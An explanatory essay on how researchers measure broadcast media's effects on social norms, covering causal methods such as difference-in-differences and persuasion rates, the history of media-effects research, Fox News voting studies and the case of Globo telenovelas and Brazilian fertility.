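# How Broadcast Media Changed Social Norms, and What the Cases Imply for Conversational AI

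## How can anyone measure what a broadcast did to social norms?

For much of the twentieth century, a handful of radio and television stations reached whole nations, each sending the same programme to a large audience at once. Chatbots such as ChatGPT now reach hundreds of millions of people. The broadcast cases are the best-measured comparison for how one widely shared source affects a society's norms.

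### Belief, perceived norm and behaviour

A social norm is a shared rule of conduct that people follow partly because they think others follow it and expect them to do the same. Having two children rather than six can be a norm, and so can staying in a bad marriage. Because norms depend on beliefs about other people, researchers have to distinguish personal beliefs, perceived norms and behaviour. A personal belief is what someone privately thinks is true or right. A perceived norm is what that person thinks, rightly or wrongly, that others in the group do or approve of. Behaviour is what the person does.

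People's private opinions can differ widely from what they think others believe. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, asked young married men in Saudi Arabia whether women should be able to work outside the home. The vast majority privately said yes (87%, according to *Understanding Cultural Constraints to Female Labor Force* (2021), which cites the study), but the men substantially underestimated how many men like them agreed. The researchers then told a random part of the sample the true level of support. Those men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and four months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home. Private support was already high; behaviour changed after the men's estimates of other people's opinions did. A later survey of students at King Saud University,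 *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely replicated the underestimation but found markedly different patterns when it asked how a mother's job affects her family, so the gap between private and perceived support depends a good deal on the question.

People often misjudge norms because they cannot survey everyone around them. According to *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, they rely on selected sources of information about what is typical or desirable, and the resulting perceptions rarely match actual rates of behaviour. Prentice and Paluck (2020), in *Social change via social norms*, describe perceived norms as hypotheses that people repeatedly test against what they see. A hotel guest, for example, notices whether a roommate hangs up the towel and revises the hypothesis accordingly. A serial that half the town watches every evening adds many such observations,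 even if its characters are fictional, and each viewer also knows that the neighbours saw it. So a broadcast could plausibly shift perceived norms without changing private beliefs.

Most of the data do not show whether a broadcast changed people's own beliefs or their perception of the norm. Birth and divorce registers record only behaviour. Births could fall because beliefs changed, because perceived norms changed, or for another reason, such as the programme telling people where to get contraceptives. Surveys usually ask for personal beliefs, but respondents may instead give the answer they learned from the radio that they are supposed to give.

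### Finding a fair comparison

The obvious method, comparing people who watch with people who don't, is misleading because audiences choose their programmes. DellaVigna and Kaplan, two economists who studied the American news channel Fox News, give the standard example. Right-wing voters are more likely to tune in to right-wing media, which makes it look as if the media persuaded them. Studies of family size face the same problem. Households that owned a television early were often richer and more urban, and such households were having fewer children anyway. Researchers can control statistically for income and schooling, but not for differences that nobody recorded.

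Researchers therefore either run their own experiment or look for a natural experiment, in which something outside people's control determines who is exposed to a broadcast. The cases rely on three designs.

The first method uses the staggered arrival of a signal. Networks and cable companies expand town by town over years, so some places receive a programme before similar places do. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) report in *Persuasion*, their survey of the field, that whether a town's cable system added Fox News between 1996 and 2000 was largely idiosyncratic after accounting for a set of known characteristics. The method's weak point is the order of expansion, because a company that wires its most promising towns first has chosen towns that were already changing.

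A second design uses terrain. A hill between a transmitter and a village can block reception, while a village at the same distance on the open side receives the broadcast. Hills also affect roads, farming and trade, so simply comparing hilly and flat places would be no better than comparing viewers with non-viewers. Researchers usually calculate the signal each village would have received over flat ground, then the signal it would receive over the actual landscape. They rely only on the difference between the two, holding the village's own altitude and ruggedness constant.

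In the third design, the researcher randomly assigns some villages or groups to listen to one programme and the rest to listen to another, so that only chance determines who hears which. Timing can also be randomized. In a Texas governor's race that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, the campaign randomly chose which media markets got its advertisements early and which got them late. Randomization removes the problem of self-selection. However, researchers can seldom afford to include more than a modest number of villages, and listening in a group assembled by a research team is an unusual way to hear the radio.

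### Difference-in-differences

Studies using the first design, and sometimes the second, usually rely on difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in exposed places with the change in unexposed places. Suppose a television signal reaches some districts of a country but not others, and researchers count yearly births per 100 women before and after it arrives.

| | Before | After | Change |
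|---|---|---|---|
| Covered districts | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Other districts | 13 | 11 | −2 |
| Difference | −1 | −2 | **−1** |

Subtracting the change in the uncovered districts from the change in the covered ones leaves −1, or one birth fewer per 100 women per year. The fall of 3 in the covered districts overstates television's effect because births were falling everywhere. The gap of 2 in the later year (9 against 11) also overstates it, because half of that gap existed before the first broadcast.

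The figure is right only if births in the covered districts would also have fallen by 2, to 10, without the broadcast. This is the parallel-trends assumption, that exposed and unexposed places would have changed by the same amount if there had been no broadcast. The districts need not start at the same level, but a careful researcher explains why they didn't, and why whatever kept births lower in the covered districts did not also make births fall faster there.

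The assumption can fail for many reasons. Electricity, a paved road or a family-planning clinic may arrive in the same years as the signal. A government may put its transmitter where births have just jumped, so some of the later fall is a return to normal. Young couples may move towards the towns with television. The estimate also depends on whether the districts are assumed to share the same absolute change or the same percentage change. The uncovered districts' fall from 13 to 11 is about 15%. If the covered districts would have fallen by that percentage rather than by 2, they would have reached 10.15, and the estimate becomes −1.15. Finally, the broadcast may affect people or places that did not receive it, which is called spillover. If women in the covered districts talk to cousins across the border and births fall there as well, the estimate will be too small.

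Researchers can't observe the births that would have happened without the signal, so they check whether births in the two groups moved in parallel in the years before it. In *What To Do (and Not to Do) with Causal Panel Analysis*, Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2023) warn against relying on this check, because a difference in earlier trends that is not statistically significant may only mean that there are too few data to detect one. They reanalysed 37 political science articles that depend on parallel trends and judged that about a quarter to a third offered compelling evidence. Several of the other articles' results no longer held once the reanalysis allowed for mild departures from the assumption. In the example above, if the covered districts were already losing an extra half a birth per 100 women over the period, television would account for only half of the estimated effect.

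### The persuasion rate

Studies of different broadcasts are hard to set side by side, because one programme may have reached a tenth of the people in its area and another nearly all of them. The persuasion rate puts yes-or-no outcomes on one scale. It is the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whom it moved. DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced it in their Fox News study, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

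f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

where T stands for the treatment group (say, people in towns with the signal) and C for the control group. The two y terms are the shares of each group that adopt the behaviour, and the two e terms are the shares that received the message. The last symbol, y0, is the share that would have adopted the behaviour with no message at all; where nobody knows it, researchers put yC in its place. Multiplying by 100 gives a percentage.

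Suppose adoption rises from 40% to 43% when exposure rises from 0 to 50%. The 3-point rise came from half the population, so it is 6 points among those reached. Of those, 40% would have adopted the behaviour anyway, which leaves 60% who could be persuaded. f is therefore 6/60, or 10%.

The two corrections can turn a small effect into a large one. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of voters received it and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, make the same point about the average effects estimated by difference-in-differences. Those averages include people who already agreed, whom the message could not have persuaded, so they understate how persuasive it was.

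The persuasion rate is only as accurate as the exposure figure, though, and audience data from fifty years ago are often poor. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political blame and donations, finds a rate of 0.94% under the most generous assumption about reach. If the message reached a tenth as many people, the same data give about 9.45%.

*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) sets out a deeper problem. The formula assumes that the broadcast provoked nobody into doing the opposite of what was intended. Even if that holds, the formula mixes two populations. The first fraction measures the effect on people who tune in because the signal is available, while y0 describes everybody. Suppose 80% of a country already hold the view being promoted, and the 10% who tune in are all doubters. The programme convinces half of them, so opinion shifts by 5 points. Dividing 5 points by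 10% gives 50 points, and dividing that by the 20% who didn't already hold the view gives a persuasion rate of 250%, when the true rate among viewers is 50%. This is an extreme case of selective viewing, but according to the paper's published abstract, the common measure often overstates the causal rate.

Norms can also spread from viewers to their neighbours, and the formula then counts the neighbours' change as if it had happened among the viewers. The resulting rate can still fairly summarise the broadcast's effect on a town, but it is a poor estimate of the effect of an hour of watching on a person.

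### Early and late adopters

When a broadcast reached different places at different times, researchers for decades estimated its effect with one standard regression, two-way fixed effects. It gives each place its own baseline and each year a shift shared by all places. The regression works well when the broadcast has the same effect everywhere and at all times. When effects grow over time, its estimates can be badly wrong. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) gives an example small enough to work out by hand.

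Suppose town A gets the signal in year 2 and town B gets it in year 3. The broadcast raises some outcome by 1 point in each town's first year with the signal, and in year 3 the effect in A grows to 4 points. The regression averages two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, A gains 1 point relative to B, which has no signal yet, so this comparison is valid. Between years 2 and 3, B gains 1 point, but it is compared with A, where the effect has just grown by 3 points, so the result is 1 − 3 = −2. The average of 1 and −2 is −½, a negative estimate for a broadcast that had a positive effect in both towns in every year it aired.

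This problem matters for norms because a norm that spreads from person to person should have effects that build over time. It has also occurred in media research. One study found that an additional newspaper raised voter turnout by 0.26 percentage points. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a survey of the problem, reports that this estimate combined effects from 10,077 county-election pairs and gave 4,605 of them a negative weight.

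Faulty comparisons overturn findings less often than the theory led people to fear. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, reran 1,430 staggered specifications from 116 economics papers with newer estimators that avoid these comparisons. The sign flipped in 12 to 15% of cases, though much of that was noise, and he estimated the chance that a statistically significant result has the wrong sign at 0.7 to 2.4%. Chiu and colleagues found a reversal in one of their 37 articles. The newer methods are also less precise. Hull found that the risk of a wrong sign is greater where many places had the treatment from the start of the data and smaller where many never got it. A reader can check both in any broadcast study. When a network eventually covers the whole country, few clean comparisons remain for the last years of its rollout.

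### Small samples and selective publication

Even when studies are well designed, published estimates can exaggerate a broadcast's effect. Suppose the true effect is −1 birth per 100 women and small studies measure it with a standard error of 1. An estimate must then be below about −1.96 to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, the published estimates will average about −2.5, even if no researcher made a mistake. With a standard error of 0.25, nearly every study would reach significance and the exaggeration would shrink to around 1%.

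Hull found no evidence of this kind of selection in his sample, which came from ten general-interest economics journals. This is somewhat reassuring about the large studies of signal coverage, but not about field experiments with a few dozen listening groups, where a striking result that is barely significant is probably an overestimate.

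## Are mass media strong or weak persuaders?

Researchers have changed their minds more than once about how strongly mass media persuade. Between the world wars, many writers assumed that the press, film and radio were powerful persuaders. By 1960 most specialists thought the media did little except confirm what audiences already believed, but that consensus later broke down. Today some well-designed studies find that a television channel converted a noticeable share of its viewers, while others find that campaigns convert almost nobody.

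### Propaganda, panic and the hypodermic needle

The propaganda campaigns of the First World War left many intellectuals worried about how easily a government or a newspaper owner could sway the public. Walter Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922) is the best-known product of that worry. Textbooks later summed up the period's outlook as the "hypodermic needle" or "magic bullet" theory, in which a message works like an injection and produces the same response in everyone who receives it.

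Probably few researchers ever believed that media messages work like injections. EBSCO's *hypodermic needle theory magic bullet theory*, a reference article, reports that scholars now question whether the theory was ever a real stage of research, and that some call it a straw man. Studies from the period support their doubts. In 1924 the political scientist Harold Gosnell sent 3,000 Chicago voters a card reminding them to register and sent nothing to 2,700 others; 42% of the first group registered and 33% of the second. He probably would not have used a control group if he had assumed that messages work like injections. The psychologists Ruth Peterson and Louis Thurstone showed films to schoolchildren in the early 1930s and got uneven results. *The Birth of a Nation* made the children's attitudes to Black Americans much more hostile, while some other films had an effect only when children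 saw two or three on the same theme.

Orson Welles's radio play of *The War of the Worlds* seemed to prove the injection theory. It was broadcast on 30 October 1938, partly as news bulletins about a Martian landing, and newspapers reported a mass panic. Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist, estimated that at least six million people heard the play and at least a million of them were frightened. He was more interested in the listeners who weren't. From 135 detailed interviews, he concluded that listeners stayed calm if they checked the story, for example by trying another station, and that anxious or credulous listeners often failed to check or checked badly. A Macmillan textbook notes that Cantril was arguing against the injection theory.

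Even his estimate of the panic is probably too high. He chose most of his interviewees because the play had upset them, and the national survey behind his totals took place weeks later, after newspapers had widely reported the panic. A ratings service that telephoned households during the broadcast found only about 2% listening to it. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that the press largely invented the panic.

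### Erie County and minimal effects

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet supplied the evidence for weak effects in *The People's Choice* (1944), a study of the 1940 presidential election in Erie County, Ohio. According to Out of the Question's *Classic Media Studies from the 1930s and '40s (A Sampling)*, 15 local interviewers, most of them women, followed 2,400 carefully chosen voters from May onwards. One group of 600 answered questions every month. The researchers re-interviewed the rest only once, to see whether repeated questioning was changing people's answers. Questioning the same people repeatedly, the innovation of the panel method, shows who changed sides, when, and what they had been reading and hearing. Separate polls can miss these changes, because the totals stay the same when equal numbers of voters switch in each direction.

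Fewer than one in ten voters in the panel converted from one party to the other. Roughly half kept the choice they had made by May, an effect Lazarsfeld and his colleagues called reinforcement. About one in seven began undecided and ended up choosing the party that their religion, income and place of residence would have predicted, which the researchers called activation. The people who followed the campaign most closely were also the most partisan, and they mostly read and listened to their own side. Because of this selective exposure, propaganda rarely reached the people it was supposed to convert.

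The study could not measure the effect of the campaign as a whole, because everyone in Erie County was exposed to it. Two effective campaigns that cancelled each other out would have produced much the same stability. In his foreword to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (1983), Maxwell McCombs also points out that several of the study's generalisations hold only for the years before television, when the vast majority of voters identified strongly with a party.

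Panel members also kept mentioning conversations. The researchers asked them whether they had recently tried to convince anyone of their political ideas and whether anyone had asked for their advice. They classed those who said yes as opinion leaders. Elihu Katz, Lazarsfeld's student, recalls in *His Master's Voice* (2022) that these leaders seemed to be better-informed users of political media than the people they influenced. Lazarsfeld therefore proposed a two-step flow, in which ideas pass from radio and print to opinion leaders and from them to less active people. Katz and Lazarsfeld tested it in *Personal Influence* (1955) by asking women in Decatur, Illinois, who had influenced their shopping, fashion, film-going and views on public affairs.

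In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz reviewed the evidence and considered the two-step hypothesis largely corroborated but in need of refinement. Opinion leaders used the media more than other people did, but most were still influenced mainly by other people, so the flow had more than two steps. Friends can pass on a broadcast's message, but they can also talk listeners out of it.

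In *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), Joseph Klapper reviewed the research and concluded that persuasive mass communication was more likely to reinforce its audience's opinions than to change them. He argued that people choose messages they agree with, interpret them to fit their views, remember the agreeable parts, and belong to groups that keep their opinions from changing. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe "minimal effects" as the consensus in political science and psychology for several decades afterwards. Klapper made an exception for new issues, where he thought mass communication was effective at creating opinions because people had none for it to reinforce.

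### Agendas, cultivation and silence

In the 1970s several researchers argued that the election studies had measured the wrong effect. Even if media did not change people's votes within six months, they could still shape which problems people considered important, what people thought the world was like, or which opinions they thought it safe to express.

McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972) tested the first possibility, which they called agenda-setting, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the most important issues and compared the answers with how much coverage each issue received. The two rankings correlated at about 0.97. With only five issues to rank, a high correlation is not so remarkable, and it doesn't show whether the voters followed the news, the editors followed the voters, or both followed events. Shanto Iyengar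 and his colleagues later addressed part of this objection by showing people newscasts edited to carry extra stories on one problem. After a week, viewers generally rated that problem as more important.

George Gerbner's cultivation theory concerned slower change. He argued that years of watching television teach people that the real world resembles the one on the screen, so heavy viewers of violent programmes overestimate danger. In his surveys, respondents chose between a "television answer" and one closer to official statistics. For example, they chose whether a person's chance of being involved in violence in a given week was one in ten, the television answer, or one in a hundred. The "cultivation differential" was the percentage of heavy viewers who gave the television answer minus the percentage of light viewers who did.

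In George Gerbner's surveys, heavy viewers more often gave answers that matched the world shown on television, but they were also older, poorer and more likely to live in dangerous neighbourhoods. When Paul Hirsch and Michael Hughes separately reanalysed the data in 1980 and controlled for several of these differences at once, most of the gap disappeared. Gerbner replied that television draws different groups towards a common outlook, which he called mainstreaming, so effects in opposite directions could cancel in the average. That may be right, but it makes his theory harder to refute. Later pooled estimates put the correlation between viewing and such beliefs at only about 0.1. Gerbner's better defence was that almost everyone watched television. If light viewers have absorbed the same messages, from the screen or from their neighbours, comparing them with heavy viewers understates the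 effect.

The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann came closest to the subject of social norms with her theory of the spiral of silence (1974). She argued that people fear isolation, so they watch for signs of which opinions are gaining ground, and the mass media supply many of those signs. People who think their side is losing keep quiet, which makes it look smaller and leads others on that side to stop talking. A perceived norm can therefore take over in public while private beliefs stay the same. To measure willingness to speak, she asked people to imagine a five-hour train journey with a stranger who held a definite view on some controversy, and to say whether they would join in the conversation. Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan (1997) pooled the available surveys and found only a faint correlation, about 0.05, between believing that others agree and being willing to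 speak. Critics add that an imaginary train journey is a poor test of whether people would dare to speak up, and that people care more about their friends' opinions than the nation's.

### Fox News

Economists later returned to the question of whether media change votes, using natural experiments that the Erie County researchers lacked. The best-known study, DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Fox News Effect*, compared voting in 9,256 American towns between 1996, when the channel launched, and 2000. Cable companies had limited channel slots and signed up at different times. By late 2000, AT&T Broadband carried Fox News in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, carried it in 7.5%. After controlling for cable and geographic characteristics, DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the towns that got the channel had not voted differently beforehand and had not been drifting to the right in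 1988–1992 or 1992–1996.

Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox News, and "The Fox News Effect" puts this at about 200,000 votes nationwide. They also gained 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which the channel did not cover, so its influence was not limited to the coverage of George W. Bush. The effect was small enough that an earlier draft of the paper found none. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) have since found an effect of similar size, using different data and differences in the channel's position in the cable line-up. They estimate that the effect grew between 2000 and 2008, as the audience increased and the coverage became more conservative.

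Estimates of Fox News's persuasiveness depend on who counts as a viewer. If viewers are people who remember watching in the past week, the channel persuaded 3 to 8% of those who were not already voting Republican. If they are people whose diaries show at least one full half-hour of viewing, the figure is 11 to 28%. Not all of these people changed their views. Turnout rose, especially in Democratic districts, and DellaVigna and Kaplan attribute at least part of the effect to conservatives who would otherwise have stayed at home, which Lazarsfeld would have called activation.

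DellaVigna and Gentzkow's 2010 survey of persuasion rates puts Fox News beside other messages:

| Message | Outcome | Without it | With it | Share reached | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder card, Chicago, 1924 | Registered to vote | 33.0% | 42.0% | 100% | 13.4% |
| Doorstep visit, New Haven, 1998 | Voted | 44.8% | 47.2% | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| Mailed cards, New Haven, 1998 | Voted | 42.2% | 42.8% | 100% (assumed) | 1.0% |
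| Independent channel NTV, Russia, 1999 | Chose anti-Putin parties | 10.7% | 17.0% | 47.0% | 7.7% |
| Fox News on cable, US, 2000 | Chose Republican | 56.0% | 56.4% | 3.7% | 11.6% |
| Free *Washington Post*, Virginia, 2005 | Chose Democrat (self-reported) | 56.0% | 67.2% | 94.0% | 19.5% |

The rates for party choice include a correction for turnout, so readers can't recompute them from the other columns. They range from 6 to 20% in the main partisan-media studies. The raw effects vary much more, with the *Post*'s effect on vote share 28 times that of Fox News.

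These estimates agree less closely than they appear to. The Fox News figure uses the diary audience; with the broader audience measure and the same comparison of towns, it would be 3.4%, below the range. For the *Washington Post* experiment, DellaVigna and Kaplan had earlier calculated 10.9%, counting non-voters differently. In the same experiment, other households received the right-leaning *Washington Times*, and they also moved towards the Democrat, though not significantly. The newspapers may therefore have influenced readers through something other than their slant.

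### Campaigns that persuade nobody

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, reached a result similar to Klapper's. They combined 40 existing field experiments on mail, telephone calls, canvassing and advertising with nine new ones, which they ran with the canvassing organisation Working America in 2015 and 2016. Their best estimate is that campaign contact has zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. Their best estimate for television and online advertising is also zero, but it is based on less evidence.

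Opposing campaigns that cancel each other out could explain the Erie County result, but not this zero effect. The experimenters assigned individuals to contact at random, and an opponent who doesn't know the assignment can't respond only to the people in the treatment group. Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day voters have already heard what they care to retain, and most of them decide by the party label on the ballot. The exceptions fit this explanation. Contact many months before the vote did persuade people, but the effect faded before election day. Contact also worked in primaries and ballot measures, where no party label separates the options, and when a campaign spent heavily on finding persuadable voters and telling them about a candidate's unusually unpopular position.

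Experiments published since then still find effects on some outcomes but not others. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment in which Americans followed left-leaning online creators during the 2024 campaign. Participants' views of the Republican Party worsened and largely stayed worse in later surveys, but registration and turnout did not change significantly. Creators who posted mostly about nonpolitical subjects had a smaller total effect, but about three times the effect per political video at the midpoint survey. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) reviews 30 systematic reviews and finds that narratives are more persuasive overall than other kinds of message, although the evidence comparing them with statistics is mixed.

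### Why both findings can be right

The amount of exposure explains part of the difference. In the working-paper version of *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that watching an extra 2.5 minutes of Fox News a week, or a little over two hours a year, raised the Republican vote share among those viewers by 0.3 points. If persuasion were proportional to exposure time, a five-minute doorstep conversation would move the vote by about a hundredth of a point, far too little for any of these experiments to detect. This calculation is crude, and it assumes that the effects of repeated exposure accumulate. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers and pundits have generally accepted that assumption.

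Dose can't be the whole explanation, because a single doorstep visit raised turnout in New Haven. Hardly anyone campaigns against voting, and most people who stay at home already think they ought to vote. A party's campaign, by contrast, faces opposing arguments, and most voters made up their minds long ago. DellaVigna and Gentzkow find a similar pattern in advertising. An extra weekly television advertisement for a new yogurt had as much effect as a 10-cent price cut among households that had never bought it. Among those that had, the effect was a fifth as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

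NTV's viewers in 1999 were closer to the first group of households. The pro-Putin party, Unity, was only a few months old, so few Russians could have had a settled loyalty for or against it, and NTV gave them a view of it that state television did not. Fox News is harder to explain this way because American party loyalties were old. The channel had up to four years to influence an audience that chose to keep watching, and it still persuaded only a small minority.

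Druckman, a political scientist who reviewed the persuasion literature, found few results that generalise, and he lists competition and time among the conditions that researchers need to specify. For social norms, some conditions make persuasion harder and others make it easier. People can hold firm views about marriage or family size, and relatives and clergy may defend those views every day. But usually no rival campaign answers a soap opera episode by episode, and viewers have no party label to guide their opinion of a heroine who leaves her husband.

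## Did telenovelas lower birth rates and raise divorce in Brazil?

Brazil's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates, fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 4.4 in 1980 and 2.9 in 1991. Among developing countries of similar size, only China had so steep a fall, and its government was trying to lower births. Brazil's military rulers had no population policy. They wanted settlers for the remote borderlands, and until the late 1970s they treated advertising contraceptives as illegal. Over the same two decades, the share of households with a television set rose from 8% to 81%.

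Demographers know that many women avoided births through sterilisation and that more of them took the pill, but they know less about why women wanted smaller families. Rising schooling accounts for a large share of the decline in births, but it doesn't match the decline's speed and geography very well. Since the 1980s some sociologists had suggested that telenovelas played a part. Telenovelas, which Brazilians call novelas, are Latin American television serials usually broadcast nightly for several months. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) tested the idea for the whole country. The more detailed results below come from the paper's 2008 draft, which gives the fullest account of the method.

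### Globo and the generals

The army took power in 1964 and saw television as a way to integrate a huge country, build a national identity, develop markets and control political news. It subsidised credit for buying sets and promoted one network, Rede Globo, which went on air in 1965. Globo had an agreement with the American company Time-Life, which taught it marketing methods that were new to Brazil. The government apparently judged Globo the best partner for its plans.

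Station licences went to political allies. General Figueiredo, the last military president, alone decided who received them. His civilian successor, José Sarney, gave many licences to companies linked to congressmen who later voted to lengthen his term from four years to five. The researchers divided Brazil into 3,659 areas, of which Globo reached 4 in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991.

Patronage is useful to researchers here because a president rewarding an ally is unlikely to have considered the local birth rate. The year a town got Globo may therefore have had little to do with its birth trend. But Globo also depended on advertising, and it reached the most developed parts of the country first, where women were already having fewer children.

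### Families in the novelas

A typical Globo novela had 60 to 80 million viewers, and because Globo made nearly all of Brazil's novelas, people across the country knew the same characters. Globo spent around $125,000 an episode, about 15 times as much as its Mexican rival Televisa. Censorship had left some serious writers short of work, and several who were in trouble with the regime took jobs at Globo. Their plots criticised machismo and traditional religion and showed women working, pursuing pleasure and leaving their husbands.

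La Ferrara and her colleagues coded the 115 novelas that Globo showed in its two most popular slots, 7 pm and 8 pm, between 1965 and 1999. Among leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one. In the network's first decade, all but two of the novelas had a childless heroine. Brazilian television did not broadcast family-planning propaganda, and nobody seems to have intended the novelas to serve that purpose. A novela usually follows four or five families, so giving each of them many children would make the cast too large to manage.

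These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast with real life, because only 27% of the heroines under 50 were married. Among those who were, 41% had no children and 33% had one, though this covers just 24 novelas. Real families were still much larger. In the 1991 census, women aged 30 to 34 had already had 3.2 births on average. In a 1994 focus group, women used photographs and drawings to portray television families as small, rich and happy, and ordinary families as poor and unhappy, with more children.

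### From transmitters to births

Globo told the researchers where each of its transmitters was, how far it reached and when it began operating. They matched this information to "minimally comparable areas", which are single municipalities or groups of them whose borders stay the same between censuses. They left out the largest 5%, where a signal might cover only a small part of the area, and kept nearly 3,500.

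Their first comparison used the average number of children that women aged 15 to 49 had ever had, in the censuses of 1970, 1980 and 1991. After allowing only for the national trend, women in areas with Globo had 0.30 fewer children. When the researchers gave each area its own baseline, the difference shrank to 0.027. Adding controls for wealth, schooling, age, marriage, religion and medical staff made it 0.030, or one child fewer for every 33 women. So nine-tenths of the raw gap came from other differences between the areas. About 41% of households owned a television over the period. If nobody else watched, the effect on women with a television would be about 0.07 fewer children each, but people also watched at their neighbours' houses.

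For the second comparison they took a 5% sample of women from the 1991 census and worked out when each woman had given birth from the ages of the children under 12 living with her. A woman with a two-year-old and a seven-year-old, for example, had given birth in 1989 and 1984. They checked the method on women under 25, whose children should all still be at home, and the reconstructed total matched the number of births the woman reported in 96% of cases. The sample gave about two million observations, each recording whether one woman gave birth in one year. They counted an area as covered only if the signal had arrived by the year before, to allow for pregnancy.

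In the published paper, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), Globo lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average. The draft's figure was 0.6 points. The published paper equates Globo's effect with that of 1.6 more years of schooling for women. That comparison makes Globo's effect look a little too large relative to schooling's, because the calculation holds household wealth constant and so leaves out any effect schooling has by raising income.

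According to Conversable Economist, the estimates imply that Globo's signal accounts for about 7% of the national decline in fertility. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If a woman's chance of giving birth is half a percentage point lower in each of the 35 years from age 15 to 49, she has 0.175 fewer children on average. Total fertility fell by 2.9 children per woman between 1970 and 1991, so Globo's share would be 6%, assuming every woman had the signal for her whole reproductive life. So even if the estimate is exactly right, at least nine-tenths of the decline had other causes.

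### Who had fewer children

The effect was concentrated among women who were old enough to have families already. The table gives the draft's figures.

| Age | Average chance of a birth in a year | Change with Globo, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 9.9% | −0.24 (not statistically significant) |
| 25–34 | 13.5% | −0.93 |
| 35–44 | 5.7% | −0.73 |

This fits what demographers know of the Brazilian decline, which came from women stopping childbearing sooner rather than starting later. The average woman had had about one child by age 24 in both 1970 and 1991. But women in their early forties had had an average of 6.4 births in 1970 and 4.9 in 1991.

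Globo also made more difference to women with little schooling. For a woman who had never been to school, the estimated reduction was 1.37 percentage points a year. It shrank by 0.18 points with each year of schooling and disappeared at between seven and eight years. The effect was weaker in wealthier households too. La Ferrara and colleagues suggest that richer and better-educated women already knew about small families from reading and from friends. These women may also have been having so few children that their birth rate had less room to fall.

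### Was it the novelas?

The evidence so far concerns the arrival of Globo, which broadcast news, football and advertisements for goods that large families couldn't afford, as well as telenovelas. Television may also have affected couples simply by changing how they spent their evenings. La Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of the network's programmes from the effect of its arrival, and they present several pieces of evidence on content as only suggestive.

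The most vivid evidence concerns children's names. The researchers took school records of children born around 1994 in 366 randomly chosen areas and checked whether the 20 most popular names in each area included the name of a main character from that year's novelas. They did in 33% of the areas with Globo and 8.5% of the areas without it. Novela names tend to be unusual, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But only 47 areas in the sample, presumably some of the most isolated in Brazil, still lacked the signal by then, and the 8.5% represents four of them. When the researchers compared areas within the same state, the gap narrowed from 24 points to 18. The names are good evidence that people watched novelas closely enough to borrow from them. But naming a daughter after a heroine is a much smaller decision than having two children instead of four, so the names don't show that novelas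 lowered birth rates.

The researchers also looked at a rival network, Sistema Brasileiro de Televisão (SBT), which started in 1980 and relied heavily on Mexican and American imports. Its arrival had no statistically significant effect on births. In the Inter-American Development Bank's *Brazilian soap operas shown to impact social behaviors*, Alberto Chong concluded that viewers have to recognise their own society in a programme before it changes what they do. The estimates are too imprecise to support that conclusion. In areas without Globo, SBT's estimated effect on a woman's yearly chance of giving birth was −0.40 percentage points, not far from the 2008 draft's −0.55 for Globo. The margin of error runs from about −1.1 to +0.3, so SBT could have had no effect or twice Globo's. The estimate is this imprecise because only 0.6% of the area observations had SBT without Globo. SBT's audience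 was also much smaller, so even identical programmes would have had less effect on an area. The abstract of the 2008 draft cited the SBT comparison as evidence, but the abstract of the 2012 paper does not mention it.

A better test uses the ages of the heroines, who were all young in some years and all mature in others. The researchers noted whether a leading character each year was within four years of each woman's age. Globo lowered the chance of a birth by 0.45 percentage points for women without such a match and by 0.75 points for women with one. New roads or clinics would not produce this pattern, because their effect would not depend on the heroine's age. But Globo's effect was larger for women over 25 anyway. If most heroines were also over 25, matched women would show a larger effect even if the match itself made no difference, and the draft has no regression that separates the two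 explanations.

Births also fell more in the years after a novela whose heroine moved up in social class, by about 0.6 points compared with 0.3 in other years. La Ferrara and colleagues point out that such plots came and went, so a steady downward trend can't explain the result. But each plot aired across the whole country at once, so the comparison rests on about a dozen years, however many women are in the sample. Brazil's economy went through booms and slumps in those years, and any of them could have affected births in the covered areas differently from births elsewhere.

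Some Brazilian scholars doubt that plots change behaviour at all. Pesquisa FAPESP, the magazine of São Paulo's research foundation, quotes one who had interviewed families about controversial storylines. She said the plots bring subjects into public debate but influence nobody's behaviour, and that no father had begun accepting a gay son just because that happened in a novela. But people may hold strong convictions about homosexuality, and a couple wondering whether to have a fifth child may be easier to influence, especially if they can't afford it.

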